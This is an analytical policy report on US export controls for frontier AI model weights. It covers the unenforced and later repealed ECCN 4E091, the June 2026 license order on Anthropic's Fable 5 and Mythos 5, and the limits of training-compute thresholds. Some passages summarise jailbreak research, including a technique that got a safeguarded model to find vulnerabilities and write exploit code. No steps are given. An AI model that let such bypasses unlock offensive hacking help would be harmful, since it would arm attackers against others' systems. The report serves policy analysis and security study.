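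These were serious measures, but they applied only to exported weights. A developer that kept its model in the United States had no duty under ECCN 4E091 to adopt any of them. A foreign intelligence service could target whichever copy of the weights had the weakest protection, and that might well have been a domestic one.

### What would have changed in practice?

For a large US developer that sold access to its models, the weight control would have changed little. Customers almost anywhere could keep using the models through an app or API. The developer could also keep copies of the weights in its own foreign data centers, or in those of another US or allied company, to give nearby customers faster service. But it would have had to bring those data centers up to the required standard and prevent anyone outside its permanent staff from accessing the weights.

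Companies would have had much more trouble transferring the weights themselves. A US developer could not have counted on permission to install a frontier model on the servers of a telephone company in India or a bank in Brazil. A local cloud company in either country could not have hosted the model, even if it met every security condition, because it was headquartered there. BIS offered data center operators from such countries a vetting process that gave them access to more chips, but passing it did not let them store controlled weights in their own facilities.

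BIS's conditions for approved data centers would prohibit API access and rented computing power for running models only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States.

### The case for the design

BIS accepted that frontier weights would have to leave the country. US developers needed foreign data centers to serve foreign customers well, and some might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead. Every additional storage site made theft more likely, even in a friendly country with good export controls. A worldwide license requirement let BIS set terms for each site before a theft occurred. BIS expected to approve most transfers by US and allied companies, so the requirement served largely to make them adopt security standards they might otherwise have put off.

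BIS's other main argument was that a staged spread of models would leave time to prepare protections against each new generation. Because BIS controlled only frontier models and let the threshold rise with open-weight releases, most trade in AI could go on without licenses.

The security argument is the stronger of the two. Expensive weights were going to be stored in many data centers around the world, and a developer suffers only part of the harm if a thief uses its model to attack a hospital. A common minimum security standard is a reasonable response, although Congress or a regulator could also impose one directly and apply it to data centers in the United States.

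The timing argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. BIS planned for a gap of about a year, and ECCN 4E091 could not protect closed models' lead once open developers had caught up. Each time those developers published a better model, the threshold could rise and exempt more closed models. This kept BIS from restricting weights whose equivalents were already freely available, but it also meant that open-weight developers, including those in China, could determine how much the control still covered.

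## Why was the weight control never enforced, and how did it end?

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule and planned to rescind it. The announcement came four months after BIS issued the rule and two days before companies had to comply with it. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026. No developer faced a penalty for exporting weights without a license during the control's twenty-two months.

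The reasons the weight control ended without being enforced are harder to establish than the dates, because most of the rule dealt with chips and published accounts of the opposition mostly describe objections to the whole rule.

### Objections to the chip quotas and country tiers

The rule sorted countries into three tiers and applied chip quotas to the middle one, which included more than 120 countries according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter by Gayed (2026). Nvidia, the leading designer of those chips, objected to the quotas and tiers, as did the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and the governments of some second-tier countries. The law firm Miller & Chevalier lists members of Congress among the critics too. US cloud companies objected to a separate cap on how much of their computing power they could place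 outside the first tier.

The critics' case was largely commercial. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, they thought the restrictions were too broad and would weaken US industry's market position. Competitors would then fill the gap and eventually match American technology. This extends the foreign availability problem, because a country that has used up its quota buys from another supplier and so helps pay for that supplier's next generation of chips.

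The strength of this argument depends on whether the other supplier has good chips to sell. In May 2025 the obvious candidate was the Chinese company Huawei, and BIS tried to discourage its potential customers when it dropped the quotas. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), BIS issued guidance that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls, so companies using them anywhere risked breaking US law. In Morrison Foerster's reading, BIS seemed to have accepted the critics' argument, at least for the time being, and had narrowed its attention to China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

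### Did anyone object to controlling weights?

The law firms' accounts do not separate objections to the weight control from objections to the rest of the rule. Wiley Rein, for example, lists the control on closed-weight models first among the rule's main parts, then reports that allies and leaders of the US AI industry thought "the Rule" could weaken competitiveness and undermine innovation. That objection could include the weight control, but it would also make sense if aimed only at the chip quotas.

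Developers probably cared much less about the weight control than Nvidia did about the quotas, which would have cost Nvidia sales from the first day. The weight control probably covered no model then on the market, and a US developer could have lost only deals to put a future closed model on the servers of a company from outside the listed destinations.

Foreign companies had more reason to object, since the control would have kept some from hosting frontier models and others from sharing their own weights freely. At least some of them probably disliked it.

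A lack of specific complaints would not show that companies accepted the control either, because a company that wants an entire rule withdrawn has no need to argue against one entry in it. The timing also discouraged detailed comments. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* gives 15 May 2025 as the last day for public comments, and anyone waiting until then to file learned two days earlier that BIS was abandoning the rule.

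Gayed attacks the weight control directly, though only after BIS had removed it. He calls it "classic central-planning overreach" and claims that it drove allied governments to negotiate with hardware suppliers outside the United States. The control could have had this effect because it covered foreign weights only if the developer had trained them on chips subject to US law, so a government that wanted its companies' weights to be free of US control had some reason to buy other chips. But the quotas gave it a much more immediate reason, and Gayed does not explain how he tells the two effects apart.

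BIS could have dropped the quotas and kept the weight control, which had a separate entry, ECCN 4E091, with its own license requirement. License Exception AIA covered both chips and weights and would have needed rewriting, but BIS regularly rewrites its chip rules, and this would have been a modest amount of work. The weight control most likely fell because it was part of a rule that the new administration disliked for other reasons. This is an inference from who was complaining and what they stood to lose.

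### Eighteen months in the regulations

Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule even though BIS had not yet formally revoked it. The older chip controls, which required licenses for China and much of the Middle East, stayed in force. BIS did not say what would replace the rule.

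An agency has to publish a new regulation to repeal an old one, so a press release could not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. Several law firms were therefore premature when they announced in May 2025 that BIS had "rescinded" it. An alert that month from Kirkland & Ellis (2025) more accurately described the rule under the heading "Rule Currently in Effect". The rule has not been in effect since November 2026, so that heading is now out of date, as is any article that treats ECCN 4E091 as current law.

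The gap between the rule's text and BIS's practice confused exporters. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (June 2025) quoted a representative of the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members had been told they could still use the rule's new license exceptions. Some members were no longer sure whether the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 applied. If the advice about exceptions was right, companies could rely on the parts of the rule that helped them while BIS did not enforce the parts that restricted them.

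Without enforcement, the rule lost its most useful feature for weights, which was the incentive to secure them. A developer that expected no penalty for exporting without a license did not need License Exception AIA, so it had no legal reason to pay for the security measures the exception required. The January 2026 deadline for those measures passed while the rule was still in the regulations and BIS was still declining to enforce it.

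In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce's announcement, issued as a press release, counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before the rule takes effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn it. Commerce had not submitted the announcement to Congress or the GAO.

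In its May 2026 answer, the GAO considered the two parts of the announcement separately, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. It agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not yet a final action that Congress could review, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the regulation. But it concluded that the instruction not to enforce the regulation was itself a rule covered by the Act.

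The distinction is sensible because the instruction immediately changed what exporters could do without being punished, while the plan to rescind changed nothing until BIS carried it out. The decision had little practical effect, though, because the GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a regulation, and BIS had not indicated whether it would submit the announcement to Congress.

Commerce was slow to replace the rule. It sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) likens BIS to a man who threw out a working toaster before buying another.

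The weight control was never enforced, so this period can't show whether it would have worked. BIS had expected the next generation of models to cross the $10^{26}$ line, so these were probably the months in which the control would first have mattered. But no developer had to upgrade a foreign data center because of it, and nobody had to work out the moving threshold $F$ to avoid a penalty. Even if no exported weights were stolen in those months, the control might still have been necessary, because developers had their own commercial reasons to guard their best models. The critics' predictions are also untested, since no company lost a sale to an enforced weight control.

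### How BIS removed it

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the weight control, although the rule mainly restricts the renting of advanced computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while BIS continued to collect comments. BIS described the rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that unusual wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

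BIS removed only part of the AI diffusion rule. The table shows the removals that Gayed and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) list and the two provisions that Morrison Foerster says BIS kept.

| Provision | What it did | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list | Removed |
| Part of section 742.6 | Required a license to send those weights to any country | Removed |
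| Section 734.9(l) | Extended US control to weights trained abroad on controlled chips | Removed |
| License Exception AIA | Let companies from listed destinations receive weights and chips | Removed |
| Definition in section 772.1 | Defined "model weights" for the regulations | Removed |
| Worldwide scope of section 734.9(h) | Extended US control over foreign-made advanced chips to all destinations | Kept |
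| License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing | Allows some exports connected with making advanced chips | Kept |

Because BIS kept section 734.9(h), it still claims jurisdiction over the chips everywhere, but it no longer claims jurisdiction over weights merely because a developer trained them on those chips. A French developer can now give its closed weights to a Polish company without US permission, unless some other control applies.

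The new rule's official summary gives no reason for dropping the weight control. It notes that the AI diffusion rule "has never been enforced" and that the new rule formalizes the rescission announced in May 2025. BIS's press release does not mention weights and justifies the new rule only as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around chip restrictions. Holland & Knight describes the removal as consistent with BIS's earlier statements that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. None of this is a finding that weights are harmless or that controlling them is impractical.

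The rest of the rule is meant to make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Such limits strengthen the case for guarding finished weights, which are more valuable to a company that cannot train its own. A possible explanation is that officials may nonetheless have seen a rival without enough computing power as a smaller worry. The new rule addresses the transfer of weights only through its controls on hardware. Holland & Knight quotes a passage of the preamble under which an exporter of chips may need a license if it has reason to know that a data center's customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI, and D:5 is the group of embargoed countries. That provision does not cover a developer that sends weights abroad without exporting any chips.

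Unpublished American weights presumably now count as EAR99, like other unlisted US technology, so the rules on end users and end uses still apply to them. Commerce had already used such rules for AI models while ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic reportedly relied on the controls on military-intelligence end uses, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. ECCN 4E091 would have been little help because the letter restricted foreigners' access to two models, and the weight control had never covered access through a service.

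## What happened when the US required licenses for two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. This is the only known case in which a government has applied export law to a frontier model because of its cyber capability. Most of the public record comes from Anthropic, which had a stake in the outcome, and from journalists who saw Commerce's letters.

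### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and at first went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program that gives vetted organizations early access so they can find and fix flaws in their own systems. Fable 5 went to the general public. Its classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking, including many that were probably harmless, because Anthropic had chosen a wide safety margin.

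Anyone who bypassed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have a model close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Before the release, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, but Anthropic warned that someone probably would eventually.

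Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service also sells access to Anthropic's models, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government within days of the release.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report. Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." He expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement also covered foreign employees of American companies, including Anthropic's own. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but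 did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Either way, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers and kept its other models online. Reddie suggests that disabling them for everyone may also have served a political purpose. American customers lost access too, although the order was aimed at foreigners.

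### Why did Commerce act?

Six days later, the government had still given no official explanation, Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post. Later accounts point to different motives.

The best-supported explanation is the Amazon report. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives the administration's version, in which Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House. Kessler said that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessing models.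 By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers later tested both the original safeguards and an improved version and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but given this assessment, it seems unlikely that CAISI wanted the model withdrawn.

Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) mentions an account from a single source that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and that officials feared the group would copy the model through distillation. Anthropic said that officials had never raised this. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the US was worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

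Concern about China would explain the letter better than the jailbreak does. It would explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, and why he restricted only foreigners' access, since a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is just as useful to an American criminal. But the evidence for that concern comes from unnamed sources.

NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* reports a third theory, that the order was political. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on surveillance and weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. However, OpenAI, which had better relations with the White House, also limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. This makes pure retaliation less likely, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

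### Could other models already do the same thing?

Anthropic's main defense was that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. In its statement on 12 June, it said that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. By 30 June it had compared models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a Chinese series of open-weight models, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All the models it tested, at least eight including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration.

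This is the foreign availability argument applied to an AI model. Hoefer calls it an "incremental-risk" approach, in which a government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. The alternative is a capability-based approach, in which a sensitive ability justifies control whether or not other models have it. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this second approach too easily, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, and proof that a model offers something new may arrive too late. He adds that it is easier to administer, since officials do not need to know what every other model can do. Its drawback is that nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability.

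Even under the incremental-risk approach, Anthropic's comparison does not settle the matter. It covered only what Amazon's technique had produced, and a more determined user might get more out of it. The underlying model was much more capable than the models in the comparison, so officials needed to know how much of that extra capability a user could reach. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of it. According to Hoefer, at least one security researcher who saw the work also disputed that it was a jailbreak and described it as defensive research. Outsiders have had to rely on such descriptions.

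Anthropic's objection to the standard was stronger. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop. MeriTalk, summarizing a Congressional Research Service report of 31 July, notes that AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But officials could conclude from the same fact that, if no safeguards are reliable, a developer perhaps should not release a model this capable to the public at all.

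Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability the user gains, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily others can find the technique. With a published scale like this, Commerce could at least have explained its threshold.

### How access came back

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at Commerce on 15 June, and talks continued for the rest of the month. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that a license would "no longer be required" to provide Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time.

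American staff at those organizations had never needed a license, but the exemption let a bank or power company on the list give its security team access without first removing the foreign members. The exemption covered only listed users, whereas License Exception ACE, the standing permission for hacking tools, allows most trade without a license and excludes certain users.

Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense if the control depended on who the users were, because officials could vet 100 organizations but not the public.

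Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. DW reports that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied lifting the restrictions to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, among other things. He wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

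Anthropic built the new classifier in under three weeks, and could presumably have done so with the models still running. Whether officials gave it that chance is an important open question.

### What applied to Mythos 5 after 30 June?

Published accounts disagree on whether Commerce fully lifted the restrictions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Commerce removed them for both models, as does MeriTalk's summary of the congressional report. S&P Global calls the reversal partial, and NDTV describes the position of Mythos 5's international users as undefined.

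These accounts are consistent if the license requirement ended but an informal restriction remained. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the export controls on both models. In the same post, it said it had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organizations and was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other partners, including foreign ones. On 1 July, it wrote that access to both models "is now restored", without saying for whom.

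Foreign partners were still waiting for access months later. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 only in September and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

| Period | License requirement | Mythos 5 in practice | Fable 5 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
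| 9–12 June | None specific to these models | A few Glasswing partners | Open to the public |
| 12–26 June | Both models, for any foreign person | Off | Off |
| 26–30 June | As before, but listed organizations and Anthropic's staff may use Mythos 5 | Returning to listed US organizations | Off |
| From 1 July | Lifted for both | US organizations first, some foreign partners later | Open to the public worldwide |

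Most likely, therefore, Anthropic no longer needed a license after 30 June to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner, but did not want to do so without the government's agreement. The text of the last letter could still show that Commerce had attached formal conditions.

### The legal theory

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. One is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS notify a company that it needs a license for an item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

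The order is lawful only if a model is an item Commerce can control, access to it counts as an export or transfer, and the risk justifies requiring a license for every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown finds something new or doubtful in each of these conditions.

Under the statute, "technology" is information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce did not identify that item. Commerce also appears to have treated a whole model as controlled technology for the first time, since ECCN 4E091 covered only weights. This objection seems the easiest to answer, because Commerce could say it meant the weights and code, which are stored on servers and can be exported like any other file.

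It is much harder to explain how a user receives an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to hosted software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Users of Fable 5 never receive its weights. Companies have relied widely on the three opinions, which were all still on BIS's website at the end of June. An agency can change its interpretation, but courts generally expect it to explain why.

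Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned with what the models could produce, such as working exploit code. That reading better fits the worry about jailbreaks, but it would justify requiring licenses for certain outputs, not blocking a Canadian from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks.

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 law to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June, and the firm takes it as a sign that BIS lacked this power. It is some evidence of that, but not strong evidence, because legislators sometimes write a bill only to remove doubt. BIS extended its chip controls to remote use by regulation in November, so it had apparently decided that existing law gave it enough authority over rented computing power.

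Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it calls using that worry to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country, unprecedented. Attackers can lie about where they are, so a ban covering only users in China would be easy to evade. That is the best argument for a worldwide rule, but such a rule has the same weakness, because an attacker who can pose as a Canadian customer can also pose as an American one.

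BIS could have taken a more orderly route by using ECCN 0Y521, a control list category that holds items while BIS works out a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use this category to publish technical thresholds that every developer could see.

### Congress and the courts

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence supported a finding of military-intelligence risk, whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before ordering it to act. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, as they read § 4817(b)(2)(B), it must complete before controlling an emerging technology.

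Kessler testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because an is-informed letter, unlike a license application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He may well be right about section 744.22(b), which provides for such letters, but his testimony does not obviously answer the members' question about the emerging technology statute, which Commerce had also invoked.

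According to S&P Global, he also warned that BIS can restrict the spread of a model if its developer bypasses the government's voluntary process, and that the industry now knows this. An executive order of 2 June had created that process, which lets developers give officials up to 30 days to examine a model before release. HSF Kramer, a law firm, questions how voluntary the process is when refusing may lead to an export control. If other developers share that concern, the letter may have affected later releases more than it affected the two models it named.

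The courts never ruled on the theory. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access.

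The Congressional Research Service listed oversight, new legislation and waiting for the courts among Congress's options. Waiting would do little to resolve this dispute now that Legion has withdrawn. Anthropic's own lawsuits concern the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

### Defenders and allies

Two days after the letter, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency. The signers argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without really reducing risk. Stamos also feared the order would set a lasting precedent against American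 models that do defensive research.

The precedent is a more convincing worry than the immediate harm to defenders. They lost little when Fable 5 went offline, because it already blocked most security work. Mythos 5 was the useful tool for them, but few organizations had it, and those on the list could use it again after two weeks. But a developer that sees a competitor lose its best model because the model found bugs in some code has a reason to make its own models refuse requests to find bugs. Anthropic's new classifier, which raises more false alarms, is a small example.

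The order also interrupted negotiations over giving ENISA access to Mythos, which Anthropic had proposed in late May. The negotiations were already slow for other reasons, so the order explains only part of the delay until September. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. The State of AI, a weaker source, says that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the episode before the G7 summit as a warning about relying on American technology.

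Chatham House objects that limits on foreign access also shut out allied AI safety institutes, whose tests help governments understand what the models can do. AISI was among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the institute did not receive the latest version. A government that wants allies to join a common control would normally want them to see the evidence for it.

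### Sorting users by nationality

The order took effect within hours, which is possible only for a hosted model. BIS had given companies four months to prepare for the AI diffusion rule.

The short deadline left Anthropic no time to separate foreign users from American ones. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but Lutnick's order also applied to foreigners inside the United States. Knowing a user's citizenship would not have been enough either, because the EAR's definition of a "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents and some refugees. Anthropic would have needed to know the user's immigration status too.

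Many users never deal with Anthropic directly. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools, automated agents and products for their own customers. A contractor in Poland may send a request through an American company's API account, and the model's developer sees only the account. Each business in the chain would have to check its own users and block requests from anyone not allowed to use the controlled model.

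HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer with such records could comply with a similar order without shutting out its American customers. But it would have to ask millions of people for identity documents, and a foreign intelligence service could use stolen or borrowed American ones.

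## Does a training-compute threshold pick out the models that matter for cyber?

Commerce's letter of June 2026 named two models and gave no general test for which others needed a license. The AI diffusion rule set a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations, which a developer could apply to its own model, but BIS was worried about what the finished model could do. Anyone who writes a new control on weights will have to choose between a quantity that is easy to count and one that is more closely related to the danger.

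### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the most careful case for a compute threshold. They start from scaling laws, the observed relationship between the number of training operations and a model's error when it predicts text. More compute goes with lower error, lower error usually with more ability, and more ability with more risk. Each of these links is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk."

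A training-compute threshold has practical advantages. One estimate puts the computing cost of a run of $10^{26}$ operations at about $70 million, so a developer works out how much compute it will use before training starts. A regulator can therefore require strong security before there are any weights to steal. A cloud provider can check the amount of compute from the use of its hardware, without seeing the developer's data or methods. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute and changes nothing else gets a weaker model.

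Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification, testing and precautionary security, and the developer could drop the precautions if tests showed that the model was harmless. The EU AI Act works roughly like this. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses "systemic risk", but the provider may try to rebut the presumption. Under ECCN 4E091, by contrast, the operation count itself triggered a license requirement. Heim and Koessler are more willing to accept this kind of rule when the threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies, as a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations did in January 2025.

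Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk changes too fast to support any fixed number. She points out that the governments that chose $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ never explained why they preferred those figures to larger or smaller ones. Her main evidence is the progress of small models. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

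These comparisons are weaker than they look because they only cover parameter counts. Training compute also depends on the amount of text, so an 8-billion-parameter model uses the same compute as a 176-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22 times as much text. Hooker has a better argument, which is that scaling laws forecast a model's error on text but have a poor record of forecasting when a particular ability will appear. She makes an exception for writing code, which has improved fairly predictably with compute and is probably the closest to hacking of the abilities she discusses.

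### Bigger models and better models

Both papers appeared before any publicly known model had passed $10^{26}$ operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first in its data. The developer xAI released it in February 2025, a month after the AI diffusion rule. From past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its cautious scenario gave about 10 for 2027, and its aggressive scenario about 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 81 by the end of 2028. Dozens of models would not by themselves overwhelm an agency that licenses chips worldwide. It is harder to tell whether they would be the models that matter for cyber.

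OpenAI's 2025 releases are the clearest reason to doubt that a training-compute threshold picks out the models that matter for cyber. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but was better at many useful tasks. In late 2024, developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this extra training stage lets a developer cut the main training run by a factor of ten without losing performance.

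*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of general ability. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scores 2.16, slightly higher than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat its rivals. A threshold at three times GPT-4's compute would have covered Behemoth but not o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

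This counts against Heim and Koessler's advice to measure only the main training run, and against their expectation that later improvements would not let a model skip generations. BIS avoided the first mistake by counting all later training too. Compute may become a better guide again. Epoch AI expected the reasoning stage to grow to a large share of total training compute, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

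There appear to be no published estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They probably passed $10^{26}$ operations, given how much developers have spent on computing, but nobody outside the companies can show it. When developers disclose too little, outsiders estimate compute from a model's capabilities, which are what compute is supposed to predict. For instance, to find models above $10^{25}$, Epoch AI searched for any whose benchmark scores matched those of models already known to be above it.

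A regulator could require developers to report how much compute they used in training. But without published figures, researchers cannot plot AISI's hacking results against training compute, which would be the most direct test of the threshold.

### How quickly does a fixed line go out of date?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, it falls tenfold after

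$$t = \frac{\log 10}{\log r} \text{ years}$$

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a 2024 estimate that $r$ is about 3. At that rate, an ability that took $10^{26}$ operations would take $10^{25}$ after about 2.1 years. Ho and colleagues estimate that $r$ is about 6, which shortens the time to 1.3 years.

Their method shows how uncertain the second figure is. They describe a model's ability as

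$$C = k \log F + b$$

where $F$ is the number of training operations, $k$ is the gain from additional compute and $b$ is the quality of the training methods. To estimate $k$, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama series, since the members of a family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. This gave an average $k$ of 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of

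$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Each family has only four models, and the answer depends heavily on which family is used to estimate $k$. With Llama 2 alone, the compute required falls by a factor of 4 a year, and with Llama 3.1 alone, by a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50. At 1, the requirement never falls, so the threshold never goes out of date. At 50, the requirement falls tenfold in about seven months. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that methods improve at the same rate for small training runs as for huge ones.

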